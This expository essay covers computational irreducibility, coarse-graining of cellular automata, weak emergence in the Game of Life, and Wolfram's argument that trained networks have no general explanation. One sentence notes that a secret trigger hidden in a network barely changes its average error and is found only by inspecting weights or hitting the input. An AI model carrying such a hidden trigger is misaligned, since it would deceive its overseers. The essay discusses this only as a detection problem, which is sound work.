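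Weather forecasters measure this kind of partial success with the Brier score. For each forecast, we take the probability given to each possible outcome, subtract 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it didn't, square the results and add them. The score is the average over all forecasts and ranges from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong outcome every time. Tabatabaei Ghomi compares two forecasters who each call six of ten rainy days correctly. One is always 60% confident and scores 0.48, while the other is always 90% confident and scores 0.66. Someone with no information who said "50%" every day would score 0.50, which is better than the overconfident forecaster's score.

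### How a defender could answer

The first half of the dilemma is weaker for computer programs than for nature. Tabatabaei Ghomi attributes the failure of exact prediction to noisy instruments, limited precision and small errors that grow. These problems affect predictions of weather and chemistry but not of a row of black and white cells. The binary-digit test for Rule 90 gives the exact color of a cell at step one million, so a strict standard still separates Rule 90 from a rule without a shortcut. A neural network is more like the row of cells than like the weather if engineers fix the order of its arithmetic.

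A defender could also define irreducibility to rule out approximate prediction. Cryptographers already do this when they call a short program a pseudorandom generator if no fast method can guess its next bit correctly noticeably more than half the time. This closes the gap that Tabatabaei Ghomi found, because a yes-or-no answer can't be nearly right and guessing scores only 0.50. Rule 30's center column may have a similar property, given how many statistical tests it has passed. But irreducibility in this sense is a much stronger claim, and nobody has proved it. A proof that any particular program is a pseudorandom generator would also prove that P ≠ NP.

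Tabatabaei Ghomi mainly criticizes philosophers who use irreducibility to define emergence. Mark Bedau, who introduced the idea of weak emergence, limited the irreducibility claim to accurate and complete derivations. Tabatabaei Ghomi objects that by this standard every physical system is emergent. Philippe Huneman proposed instead that the details of an emergent phenomenon are irreducible while its large-scale behavior is regular. Whether a system can be like that is partly an empirical question, and two physicists tested it on Wolfram's 256 elementary rules.

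### Grouping cells into blocks

Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld reported their first results in 2004, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, and gave a fuller account in 2006, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*. Coarse-graining means replacing groups of small parts by single summary values and tracking only those. Their procedure has four steps:

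1. Cut the row into blocks of N cells.
2. Work out what each block becomes after N steps of the original rule. Influence travels at most one cell per step, so the result depends only on the block and its two neighboring blocks.
3. Choose a projection, which is a table that gives every possible block a single color and gives at least two different blocks the same color.
4. Check whether the colors of three neighboring blocks always determine the color of the middle block N steps later.

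If f is the N-step rule for blocks and P is the projection, the last step asks for a rule g such that

P(f(x₁, x₂, x₃)) = g(P(x₁), P(x₂), P(x₃))

for all blocks x₁, x₂ and x₃. When such a g exists, it is a cellular automaton in its own right. Running it for t steps gives exactly the colors that we would get by running the original rule for N × t steps and then projecting. It loses detail but makes no errors about what it keeps. It also saves work, because one update of g replaces N² updates of the original.

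Rule 146 makes a good example because its patterns look random. Take blocks of three cells, and let the projection turn an all-black block into a black cell and every other block into a white one. With 1 for black, the tables are:

| Three cells | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New center cell under Rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
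| Projection of the block | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New center cell under Rule 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To find the coarse rule, we need to know when a block will be all black three steps from now. Three neighboring cells are all black only if the five cells above them were all black. If the leftmost of the three came from 100, the second would have to come from 001, and the third would then come from 010 or 011 and be white. If the leftmost came from 001, the second would already be white. Likewise, five black cells need seven above them, and seven need nine. The middle block is therefore all black after three steps exactly when all three blocks were all black at the start. A projected cell thus becomes black exactly when it and both its neighbors were black, which is Rule 128.

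Rule 128 is easy to predict because a cell is black at step t only if every cell within t places of it was black at the start. This makes it possible to predict some of Rule 146's behavior without running it. If Rule 146 starts with 27 black cells that fill nine blocks exactly, with white blocks around them, the number of all-black blocks must fall from 9 to 7, 5, 3, 1 and, after 15 steps, 0.

But the forecast leaves out most of what happens. If the starting cells are random, only one block in 512 will be all black after three steps. The coarse picture soon turns almost completely white, while Rule 146 goes on producing an irregular pattern in the individual cells. When Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced a small segment of a starting row with another that had the same projection, the difference spread through the detailed pattern without limit, but the coarse picture stayed the same. They also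 found pairs of six-cell blocks whose differences die out after a few steps. Merging those pairs loses nothing of long-term importance, but it only reduces the number of block types from 64 to 62.

### Which rules gave way

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. They tried every projection onto two colors for blocks of up to four cells. They also used a second method that merges two block types, then any others that must be merged for consistency. In the two-color results, no simple rule turned into a complicated one. Many of the 240 coarse-grainings don't simplify the rule much, though. For example, rules that only add, such as Rule 90, coarse-grain to themselves.

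Israeli and Goldenfeld's most striking success was reducing Rule 110, which can perform any computation, to Rule 0, under which every cell turns white after one step and stays white. Rule 110 never produces the block 01010, so that block can appear only in the starting row. If the projection colors 01010 black and the other 31 five-cell blocks white, every coarse cell is white from the first coarse step onward. The resulting prediction, that 01010 will never appear after the starting row, is always true, but Israeli and Goldenfeld call it trivial.

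They found a more informative case in a 14-color automaton that Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik designed to imitate every other automaton. Grouping its cells in pairs reduces it to a four-color rule in which every cell keeps its color. This coarse version tracks three kinds of lasting structure and ignores the rest. But the design leaves some entries in the automaton's rule table unspecified, and the result depends on setting those entries to leave the cell unchanged. An artificial example makes the logical point without such choices. If every cell holds a letter that follows Rule 110 and a digit that follows Rule 128, the whole system can perform any computation, yet the digits are easy to predict.

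The 16 rules for which the method failed are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with their mirror images and their versions with black and white exchanged. They are the only elementary rules that do more than add and in which flipping one particular outer neighbor always flips the result. The second property lets us construct a previous row for any block, one cell at a time, so every block can appear at any step. The trick that worked for Rule 110 can't be used on these rules because it relies on a missing block.

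Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched for reductions of one elementary rule to another using larger blocks, of up to seven cells. Seven-cell blocks have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible projections, so the search assigned colors to blocks one at a time and backtracked whenever it reached a contradiction. It found 56 new reductions, all with blocks of five or six cells, but none for the 16 resistant rules. Nobody knows whether even larger blocks would work for those rules or how to prove that they wouldn't.

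Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect, but have not proved, that almost every cellular automaton can be coarse-grained at a large enough scale. For blocks of seven cells, the table of an elementary rule takes about 14.7 million bits to write out, but the original rule's eight bits determine all of it, and a table with so much regularity is easier to simplify. With blocks of two cells, about a third of the elementary rules reduced to two colors, compared with one in 16 million four-color rules picked at random. Part of the evidence comes from counting missing blocks, which yield only trivial predictions like the one for Rule 110.

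The 2026 preprint *From "More Is Different" to Algorithmic Emergence* takes the opposite view, describing concise large-scale laws, including those that Israeli and Goldenfeld found, as lucky exceptions. It argues that most possible data have no concise large-scale description, and that no algorithm can always find the best one where it exists. The first claim resembles the earlier point about tables filled by coin tosses, and it reveals little about a system with simple rules and an orderly starting state, because data from such a system are far from typical. The second is a good reason not to expect a general method, but searches limited to one block size can still succeed, as they did here.

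### Pockets of reducibility

Wolfram calls a predictable feature of an irreducible system a pocket of reducibility. In *Can AI Solve Science?* he states that every irreducible system has infinitely many such pockets and that science mostly works inside them. Rule 110 makes the existence of infinitely many pockets seem plausible, but also less impressive. Israeli and Goldenfeld found new missing blocks that contained no smaller missing block at every block size they checked, and each one gives another prediction that is true but nearly useless.

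As Wolfram notes in *A New Kind of Science*, a pocket of reducibility exists only where a short computation can get from a system's description to the feature we want. A short description is not enough, since even Rule 30's pattern has one. Rule 110 has some pockets for limited periods. When a row contains only a few widely separated structures, we can calculate where they will be until they collide, without updating every cell.

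The model case is a gas, whose molecules move in a way that Wolfram considers irreducible. According to *Prediction* (2010), we can follow a single air molecule for only a few collisions. Yet temperature and pressure are enough to describe the whole gas usefully, as the Wolfram Institute's *What Is Consciousness?* points out. If we halve the volume of a gas at a fixed temperature, its pressure roughly doubles, and we can predict this without following any molecules. In *Observer Theory*, Wolfram treats this as normal for an observer, who extracts one pressure from countless molecular impacts on a piston.

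Pressure is predictable partly because it is an average. The typical relative variation in an average of n small, nearly independent contributions shrinks like 1/√n. A cubic meter of ordinary air has about 2.5 × 10²⁵ molecules, so the variation is on the order of one part in five trillion. Rule 30 has a similar regularity even though it resists coarse-graining into blocks. About half of the first billion cells in its center column are black, but knowing this doesn't help predict the color of any one cell.

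Wolfram warns that we can't tell in advance whether the pockets will include the things we care about. Some features of the weather may follow patterns that a neural network can learn. But if whether it will rain tomorrow lies outside every pocket, we can only find out by computing the weather explicitly, which may take an impractical amount of work. Prediction can also be easier when we ask for less detail. People who predict how a protein folds usually want its overall shape, not the position of every atom.

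Wolfram also tested whether a neural network could find pockets by itself. The network had 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters, and it trained on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton 64 cells wide. Given the first half of a pattern, it continued the simple regions correctly but the complicated ones only roughly. This fits Wolfram's view, but it is weak evidence that no shortcut exists, because another design or longer training might have found one.

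### Smooth averages in trained networks

Trained networks also have predictable averages. The loss of a language model measures how badly it predicts text. For a single token, it is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and researchers average this over a large body of text. As they build larger models and train them on more data, the average falls along a smooth curve. For the number of weights N, the curve often has the form

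L = E + A / N^α

where E, A and α are constants fitted to smaller models. If α is 0.3, for example, doubling N reduces the second term by about 19%. Engineers can use such a curve to estimate the loss of a large model before paying to train it, which is a very large saving of work.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, make the case that regularities like this are the beginnings of a real theory, which they call learning mechanics. They think the difficulty is complexity, not secrecy, since researchers can record every weight and every intermediate value during training. Their examples of simple empirical laws include three that relate different quantities:

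| Regularity | What it relates | What it leaves open about one network |
|---|---|---|
| Neural scaling laws | Average loss and the size of the model, its data or its computation | Which answers are wrong |
| Edge of stability | The curvature of the loss and the size of each training step | What the finished weights compute |
| Neural feature ansatz | A layer's weights and the output's average sensitivity to the layer's inputs | Why one input gives one particular output |

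The edge of stability is the least obvious of these. In many experiments where training uses steps of size η, the largest curvature of the loss rises to about 2/η and hovers there, while the loss keeps falling unevenly. With a step size of 0.01, that means a curvature near 200, whatever the network has learned to do. Along a direction where the loss curves upward like s·x²/2, each step multiplies the distance x from the minimum by 1 − ηs. If the curvature s is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots by more than the last, and training would be expected to break down.

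People measured these laws first and are still looking for the reasons behind them, roughly as they were with Kepler's laws before Newton. Simon and colleagues list Kepler's laws among the physics counterparts of scaling laws. Their paper lists predicting scaling laws as an open problem, so engineers who rely on a fitted curve have to assume that it will continue beyond the models they have tested. Simon and colleagues also expect the theory to fail for many small or handmade networks, which would include the parity chain.

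Individual answers can also change abruptly while the average loss changes smoothly. In the pair of runs described in the first section, a rounding difference changed the model's first choice from "know" to "have". If "have" was the right word, the loss on that token fell only from 0.82 to 0.76. Averaged over a million tokens, the change would be about 0.00000006. The text after that word could be completely different without a noticeable change in the loss curve.

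The average also doesn't show which inputs a network gets wrong. A five-bit parity network can be altered in 32 ways so that it gives the wrong answer for exactly one string. All 32 altered networks have the same error rate, 1/32, but each fails on a different string. Two language models with equal loss may likewise fail on different questions. They may also reach the same answers by different internal means, as the 30 trained parity networks did.

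A scaling law explains something by Woodward's standard, since an engineer can use it to work out what the loss would have been with twice as many weights, but not what would have happened if someone had changed one word of the prompt or removed one neuron. Simon and colleagues don't intend their theory to answer everything, and remark that a map at the full resolution of the world would be as big as the world. They leave much of the detail to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the parts of a particular trained network produce its behavior. They compare their own field to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology.

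This division of labor matters most for rare failures. A secret trigger like the one described earlier hardly changes a network's average error, so someone who suspects one can find it only by examining the weights or happening to try the right input.

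## Whether a step-by-step run can itself be the explanation

Coarse-grainings and scaling laws leave out most of what a system does. If the rest has no shortcut, the only way to derive it is to run the system step by step. No shorter account then exists, so it may be unfair to complain that the run doesn't explain the behavior. Mark Bedau defends a similar view, mostly with examples from Conway's Game of Life.

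### Following the causes in the Game of Life

The Game of Life runs on an endless grid of cells, each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three of them are. Some patterns are easy to follow. A two-by-two block never changes, because each of its cells has three living neighbors and no cell outside it has more than two. A glider, which has five living cells, reappears every four steps one cell further along a diagonal.

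The R pentomino also has five living cells, but it grows into an irregular pattern that keeps changing, and it is hard to tell in advance whether the growth will ever stop. Anyone who runs it finds that it settles down after 1,103 steps. By then it consists of six gliders moving away and, in an area of 51 by 109 cells, small patterns that either stay the same or blink.

Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, calls a large-scale property weakly emergent if we can derive it from the small-scale rule and the starting conditions, but only by simulation. The end of the R pentomino's growth is one of Bedau's examples. The case for treating the simulation as an explanation has four premises:

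1. Large-scale things consist entirely of small-scale things in some arrangement, as a glider consists of five living cells.
2. The small-scale rule causes every change, so a run that follows each cell reproduces all the causes of the outcome.
3. If a property is weakly emergent, no shorter derivation of it exists.
4. A derivation can explain an outcome even if it is too long for anyone to take in.

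The first two premises are hard to dispute for a cellular automaton. They also ensure that the run follows causes to their effects, which Hempel's theory didn't require. *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* (Bedau, 2008) calls this "crawling the causal web" and adds that talking about derivations doesn't commit one to Hempel's theory.

The third premise concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. If someone discovered a shortcut for the R pentomino, that would show that the fact that its growth stops was never weakly emergent. Bedau also imagines a calculator many orders of magnitude faster than any person. It might seem to give the answer instantly, but it would still have to go through every step.

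This makes the premise as hard to prove as the claim that Rule 30 has no shortcut. In 1997 Bedau wrote that, as far as anyone knows, we can only let the R pentomino run. *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 2003) calls running it "the only way" but gives no new proof. The run also isn't quite enough by itself, because no finite number of steps can show that growth has stopped for good. Someone has to notice that the remains are blocks, blinkers and similar patterns, and that the gliders will never hit anything, then reason that such patterns never grow.

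The fourth premise is more plausible than it may sound. A proof can explain its conclusion in 30 steps or in 300, and there seems to be no particular number of steps at which it stops explaining. Historians often explain a war by describing what led up to it, and few readers object that the account contains no formula. If a long chain of causes produced an outcome, a short account would have to leave some of them out.

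### Making "only by simulation" precise

Huneman (2008), in *Emergence Made Ontological?*, gives a computational version of this idea, in which emergence belongs to processes instead of properties. Suppose a row of cells alternates between black and white, and every cell changes color at each step. Anyone can find the state at step n by checking whether n is odd, so the process isn't emergent. But if the same blinking pattern appeared at the end of a long simulation that nobody could have shortened, it would be the result of an emergent process.

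Joshua Epstein, who builds computer models of societies, had objected that the outcome of a simulation always follows from the rules for its parts. A correct description of a bee includes how it responds to other bees, so enough bees will produce a hive. Epstein concluded that either everything in a simulation is emergent or nothing is. Huneman answers that "follows from" has two meanings. We can always deduce the outcome by simulating every part. In some systems, we can also deduce a much later overall state from an earlier one without simulating the parts. Huneman calls a process emergent when this second kind of deduction is impossible.

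Huneman uses a theorem by Samuel Buss, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis to show that the difference doesn't depend on human abilities. The theorem is about many identical machines, each in one of a few states. At every step all of them receive the same signal, 0 or 1, and change state according to a table for that signal. The next signal depends on how many machines are in each state.

Some rules for the signal don't name any particular state, such as "send 0 if every state has the same number of machines, and otherwise send 1". Under such a rule, the signal can change only after machines from two different states enter the same state. Until then, each group of machines moves between states without changing size. Groups can merge only a few times, so the signal soon stops changing and a predictor can jump ahead.

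Other rules do name states, such as "send 1 if more than half of the machines are in state A". When such rules are allowed, predicting a distant step is PSPACE-complete. This means it is at least as hard as any problem a program can solve using memory bounded by a fixed power of the input length, with no limit on running time.

This gives "only by simulation" a clear meaning, though the result is weaker than Huneman suggests. It rules out a fast general method only if some problems in PSPACE lie outside P, which no one has proved. Huneman adds that the argument would survive even if P equaled NP, because NP is strictly smaller than PSPACE, but no one has proved that NP is strictly smaller either. Like the theorem about Rule 110, the result concerns a whole class of systems, so particular starting states could still have shortcuts. It therefore supports Bedau's third premise in general but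 doesn't establish it for the R pentomino.

### Causes that make no difference

Bedau concedes from the start that derivations by simulation are "awash with accidental information". Suppose we put a blinker 10,000 cells away from the R pentomino. Influence travels at most one cell per step, so the blinker can't affect anything near the R pentomino in 1,103 steps, but a full run still updates the blinker at every step.

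Bedau is right to reply that we can still derive the outcome, but the objection was about explaining it. Kyburg's example of the salt under a spell shows that a valid derivation can contain an irrelevant premise. A better defense would be to leave the irrelevant parts out of the run. A simulation without the blinker is shorter and reaches the same result, so the full run wasn't the shortest derivation. We can likewise delete a network's idle neurons without changing its output.

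But trimming removes only the causes that have no effect at all. A cell may change its neighbors at the next step and still make no difference to the final result, just as a single collision makes no difference to the temperature at which a gas settles. A single run doesn't contain information about which causes matter, so someone has to change the cell and run the system again, or reason about the rule.

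### Two streams of gliders

A run may also explain why something happened once without explaining why things of that kind keep happening. Bedau accepts this and illustrates it with two patterns that each send out six evenly spaced gliders along a line. One is an irregular jumble that happens to do so, and the histories of its individual cells fully explain the gliders.

The other pattern is a glider gun, which fires a glider every 46 steps. Here too the cell histories account for all six gliders, but they omit that the pattern is a gun and that guns always fire evenly spaced gliders. If something had destroyed the first six, the gun would have fired more. Many other arrangements of cells are also guns and would have produced a similar stream. Bedau compares this to a transit strike that makes everyone late for work by filling the roads with cars. We could explain each delay by listing the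 cars ahead, but everyone would still have been late if the cars had been different.

Bedau calls such large-scale explanations autonomous because they could still be true if the small-scale histories had been different. On this view, a run is the whole explanation only for accidents like the first stream. For the gun, the run leaves out how the outcome would have differed under other conditions, which Woodward requires of an explanation.

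The example is also a problem for the third premise. After 46 steps, the gun is back in its starting state, with one more glider moving away. The same state always leads to the same result, so the gun will keep firing every 46 steps as long as nothing gets in the way. We can therefore say when the millionth glider will appear without running 46 million steps. Bedau counts being a glider gun as a weakly emergent property, but the gun's steady stream of gliders has this shortcut. The run is compressible because it repeats, and that repetition is also why "it's a gun" is a good explanation.

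However, we can sometimes predict a system's overall behavior without being able to predict its details. In a variant that Bedau calls 2-2 Life, a cell is alive at the next step only if exactly two of its neighbors are alive now. Almost any starting pattern that is dense enough to grow turns into an irregular mass that spreads across the grid. We can rely on this spreading, but Bedau holds that only a run will show exactly which cells are alive at a given step. The run explains those details, while the general rule about spreading lets us conclude that the pattern would still have spread if a few starting cells had been different.

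People learned that rule by watching many simulations, and a regularity known only in this way still needs an explanation. Even so, many runs can support claims that one run can't. Huneman (2012), in *Determinism, predictability and open-ended evolution*, describes how researchers compare simulations with different settings to predict what kind of behavior will occur, even when they can't predict the details. Symons (2008), in *Computational Models of Emergent Properties*, argues that computational models can plausibly explain particular cases of emergence but don't settle what emergence is in general.

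### Outcomes that have no pattern

Some things that require a simulation don't seem to need explaining. By Bedau's definition, a random-looking jumble of cells is weakly emergent if only a run can produce it. In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain objects that such jumbles show no organization, and therefore adds the condition that the large-scale state must itself be compressible, meaning it has a shorter description than a list of every cell's color.

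Berenstain's example is a 12-by-12 grid with 28 black cells. Listing the color of every cell takes 144 bits. Berenstain says listing only the black cells takes 29 bits, but that is far too low, since picking out one cell among 144 takes about seven bits. The most efficient code for grids with 28 black cells needs about 99 bits, plus a few more to state the number 28. The grid is still compressible, but much less than Berenstain's figure implies.

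A more serious problem is that Berenstain relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which doesn't depend on how long a program takes to run. The center column of Rule 30 looks random, but a one-line program can print as much of it as we like by running the rule. By this measure, almost any large state that a simple rule produces from a simple start is compressible, including the jumbles that Berenstain wants to exclude. The condition can exclude a jumble only if the starting state was already complicated.

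Huneman also wants to exclude random patterns and proposes a more practical test, which uses existing filters that search an automaton's history for regular regions and for structures that move between them. In a run of Rule 22 from a random start, one filter found no regular regions. Huneman expects this method to exclude many random patterns, though perhaps not all.

Whether an outcome has a pattern affects what a run can explain, however we draw the line. When there is a pattern, people will want to know why it formed, and a run falls short as it does for the glider gun. This problem doesn't arise for outcomes without a pattern. So Berenstain's condition, which is meant to strengthen weak emergence, limits it to the cases where a run alone is least satisfying as an explanation.

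### Opaque to whom?

We have so far treated the lack of a shortcut as a fact about the system, but the philosopher Jessica Wilson doubts that it is more than a fact about what we can know. Berenstain answers by comparing it to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no consistent set of axioms that a program could list is enough to prove every truth about whole numbers. This isn't because human minds are finite. The comparison is fair up to a point, but Gödel proved his theorem, while the lack of a shortcut is still a conjecture for most systems.

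Epistemic opacity, by contrast, depends on who is looking. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defines it in two strengths:

- A process is epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if that person doesn't then know all the elements of the process that matter for knowledge.
- It is essentially opaque to someone if that person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

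A large simulation is essentially opaque to people because nobody could examine and justify each of its steps. It might not be opaque to a being with a much better memory. Bedau's imaginary calculator could know every step of the R pentomino's growth but would still have to go through them. Conversely, a long chain of parity units follows a simple rule but could overwhelm anyone who tried to trace it unit by unit.

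Someone can know every element of a system without understanding it, as Wolfram's network of about a hundred weights shows. Humphreys's definition covers only the elements that matter, and he notes that a step in a proof may matter to one reader and be trivial to another. For a trained network, finding out which elements matter is often most of the problem.

Humphreys was replying to Frigg and Reiss's *The Philosophy of Simulation*, which argues that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. One of its examples is a pendulum with a hinge in its arm. A formula describes the motion when the hinge is locked, but someone has to calculate it numerically when the hinge is free. Frigg and Reiss point out that the symbols for angle and position mean the same thing in both cases. If a mathematician invented functions that solved the free pendulum, mathematics would advance, but the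 model would relate to the world just as before.

Humphreys replies that a formula would change something important, because it would remove the opacity between the model and its results. Humphreys also objects to arguments about what computers could do "in principle". Frigg and Reiss imagine a computer that calculates every state instantly, but a weather model that takes a million years to run is useless for forecasting.

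Frigg and Reiss are right that whether a long derivation explains anything is an old question, and they acknowledge that simulations are often less revealing than formulas because their general features are harder to see. Humphreys is also right that computers have made a once-rare difficulty routine. Frigg and Reiss grant that there is one newer problem. When a simulation gives a wrong result, the fault may lie in the model or in the calculation, and scientists may be unable to test the two separately. A forward pass mostly avoids this problem because it carries out the network's own steps, but it can still be opaque.

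### Proofs too long to read

Mathematicians have faced a similar situation since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-color theorem, which states that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring countries differ. Appel and Haken showed that a smallest map needing five colors would have to contain at least one of more than a thousand arrangements of countries. The computer then checked that any map needing five colors and containing one of these arrangements could be reduced to a smaller map that also needs five. There is therefore no smallest map needing five colors, which means that no map needs five.

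Philosophers at first mostly debated whether this was a proof in the usual sense, since no person could check it all by hand. Humphreys regards that debate as an unfortunate distraction. Neil Robertson and three colleagues reduced the list to 633 arrangements in the 1990s, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a proof checker verified in full. This left little room for doubt about the theorem, but many mathematicians still wanted to know why four colors are enough. The proof gives a separate reason for each arrangement, and the cases have little in common except that together they cover every map.

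The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is far longer. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge released it on November 20, 2026, after finding it with Anthropic's AI, Claude. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and the communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. At 50 lines a page, it would fill 340,000 pages. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes computer checks that also confirmed a 76,000-line version, which appeared on November 25.

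Nobody has to read such a proof to know that the theorem is true. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already given a formal statement of the hypothesis. A person can read a statement like this to confirm that it expresses the right claim and leave the millions of steps to the checker. Mathematicians now use Lean this way for other major results. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Lean played a major role in both projects on the equations of fluid flow that became public in September.

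The two versions of the Riemann proof establish the same theorem, but the second is more than 200 times shorter. Anyone who took the first version's length as a sign that no short proof existed would have been shown to be wrong within five days. Bedau's third premise could rest on the same mistake, since people usually believe that a run is incompressible because they haven't managed to compress it.

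The shorter version isn't necessarily an explanation. It would still fill about 1,500 pages, and a list of 633 cases didn't satisfy people who wanted a reason for the four-color theorem. Formal proofs also spell out many steps that a mathematician would skip, so the number of lines is a rough guide at best. Having intermediate results that people can grasp, as Wiles's proof does, matters more than length.

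Even an unreadable proof can cover more cases than a run. The four-color proof covers every possible map, while a run of the R pentomino covers one starting pattern. A comparable result for a network would be a proof of a statement about all of its inputs. Traces for individual inputs would not be enough unless they covered every input.

### What the trace of a network explains

A forward pass fits Bedau's first two premises well. Apart from rounding, the weights and the values in one layer fully determine the values in the next, so the trace is a complete record of how the network produced one output. It can also rule out false explanations that the output alone would allow, as with the twin systems of He and colleagues.

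Whether the third premise holds depends on the network. It fails for the parity chain, because the chain's rule explains the output better than the trace does. As with the glider gun, the trace leaves out the regularity that would also have held for other inputs.

At the other extreme, imagine a network that has learned to reproduce a large table of coin tosses. It answers 1 for a certain input because training rewarded it for matching the table, which has a 1 there. But to explain how the weights produce that 1, we may only be able to follow the numbers through the layers, as we would follow the cells in the jumble that happened to send out six gliders. That trace may be the best explanation there is, and its length is no reason to reject it.

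Both networks produce lists of numbers, so it is hard to tell from a trace which case it belongs to. To find out, someone has to change values and rerun the network, or reason about the weights.

A step-by-step run also doesn't show which patterns to look for. Humphreys quotes Steven Weinberg, who describes a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water and asks how anyone would recognize turbulence or temperature in the mountain of tape it would produce. The numbers in a network's trace are unlabeled too. A person has to think of a description, such as "this value holds the parity so far", and then test whether it fits other runs. If every attempt fails, the trace doesn't show whether the output follows no pattern or people haven't thought of the right description yet.

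## Wolfram's argument that trained networks cannot be explained

Wolfram thinks that when nobody can find a description that fits a network's trace, probably none exists. He argued this in August 2024, in the same essay that contains the hundred-weight network described in the first section. Most of the essay is about even simpler systems, which he designed so that a person could see every step of what a trained system does. He saw little in the resulting pictures that looked like a mechanism. Training seemed to have picked out a complicated process that happened to give the right results.

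### Teaching a grid of rules to stop on time

In an ordinary cellular automaton, every cell follows the same rule at every step. In what Wolfram calls a rule array, each position in the row has its own rule at each step, chosen from a set of two. These choices roughly correspond to a network's weights, because training sets them and they stay fixed while the array runs.

The training method is random mutation. A program switches the rule at one randomly chosen position, runs the array again, and keeps the switch unless it makes the result worse. In the first experiment, the goal was a pattern that starts from a single black cell, survives for exactly 50 steps and then dies out, leaving every cell white. The two available rules were Rule 4 and Rule 146:

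| Three cells above | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Many mutations didn't bring the lifetime closer to 50, but occasionally one produced a jump, and the search reached its goal. Other random sequences of mutations led to other arrays, some of which were simple and needed only a few mutations. In most of the arrays, the black cells formed an irregular pattern that happened to die at the right time.

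A person can do the same job in a much more obvious way. If every position uses Rule 4, the single black cell stays in its column forever. Wolfram points out that one well-placed Rule 146 is enough to end the pattern. Suppose the position below the black cell uses Rule 146 at the step where the pattern should stop. The three cells above that position are 0, 1, 0, so it turns white. Its neighbors use Rule 4 and have 0, 0, 1 and 1, 0, 0 above them, so they stay white. The row is now blank, and neither rule can produce a black cell from a blank row. Placing the Rule 146 ten steps later would make the pattern last ten steps longer, so this array has the kind of explanation Woodward asks for.

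Mutation normally misses this solution. The design works only if about 150 positions hold the right rule, 50 in the black cell's column and 50 on each side of it. An array filled by coin tosses would meet that condition about once in 10⁴⁵ tries. Irregular solutions are presumably so much more common that random changes usually reach one first.

Wolfram repeated the experiment with two rules that depend on only two cells above. AND turns a cell black if both are black, and XOR turns it black if exactly one is. XOR is therefore the two-bit unit of the parity chain. This time the pattern had to last 30 steps. One successful run tried 1,705 mutations and kept 780, and none of the solutions he shows looks as if someone designed it.

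And+Xor arrays can also compute functions of several bits. Both rules give 0 when both inputs are 0, so no array can output 1 when all its inputs are 0, but Wolfram found arrays for every three-bit function that gives 0 in that case. One of these is the function that Rule 30 applies to a cell and its two neighbors. The smallest arrays for it have no obvious structure. Wolfram also built an array by hand from a formula for Rule 30, with a part for each operation in the formula. This array is easy to follow, but it is larger than the ones that mutation finds and considerably larger than the smallest ones.

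### Learning a function in 50,000 mutations

The experiment closest to ordinary machine learning used the same function f as the hundred-weight network. This function jumps between a few fixed values, including 0 and 1. The positions of single black cells in the top and bottom rows represent the input x and the output, respectively. The program added up the errors over all the training examples and kept any mutation that didn't increase the total.

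After 50,000 mutations, the array came close to computing f. Runs with different random choices almost always succeeded too, and each produced a different array. The black cells between the top and bottom rows form an irregular pattern, and Wolfram could not find any part of it that, for instance, checks whether x is above or below the point where f jumps.

He then tried every possible starting row, including rows with many black cells, which the training examples never contained. The bottom row was most often blank. The next most common results were the position for 0 alone and the position for 1 alone, followed by both together. Small changes to the starting row could switch the result, and Wolfram found no simple way to describe which changes did.

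The details of the grid don't seem to matter much. Wolfram also trained a layered network in which each unit takes a majority vote of the units in the previous layer, and each connection either passes a value unchanged or flips it. After 1,000 mutations the network computed f without error, but the arrangement of its connections still looked random.

Wolfram compares training to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, instead of making bricks to fit. If someone asks why the wall has a certain pattern, the only answer is that those were the stones available.

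### The argument and the trade-off

The argument that Wolfram draws from these experiments has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training keeps whatever gives the right outputs, whether or not a person could understand it.
2. The programs that training finds in this way are typically computationally irreducible.
3. An irreducible process has no general account of why it works, although it always contains limited pockets of reducibility.
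4. Trained networks therefore have no general explanation beyond such pockets.

People can trace every step of a trained network, but Wolfram expects them to find only that it "happens to work". He accepts that large networks show regularities, such as smooth training curves, but doubts that these will reveal much about how a network processes information.

Wolfram also argues that a system's computational power trades off against its understandability. Engineers can guarantee in advance what a system will do only if they make it reducible, but they have to allow irreducible behavior for it to use computation as fully as possible. If training were required to produce understandable networks, the networks would therefore lose much of their power, and he thinks they would be unlikely to succeed as they do now.

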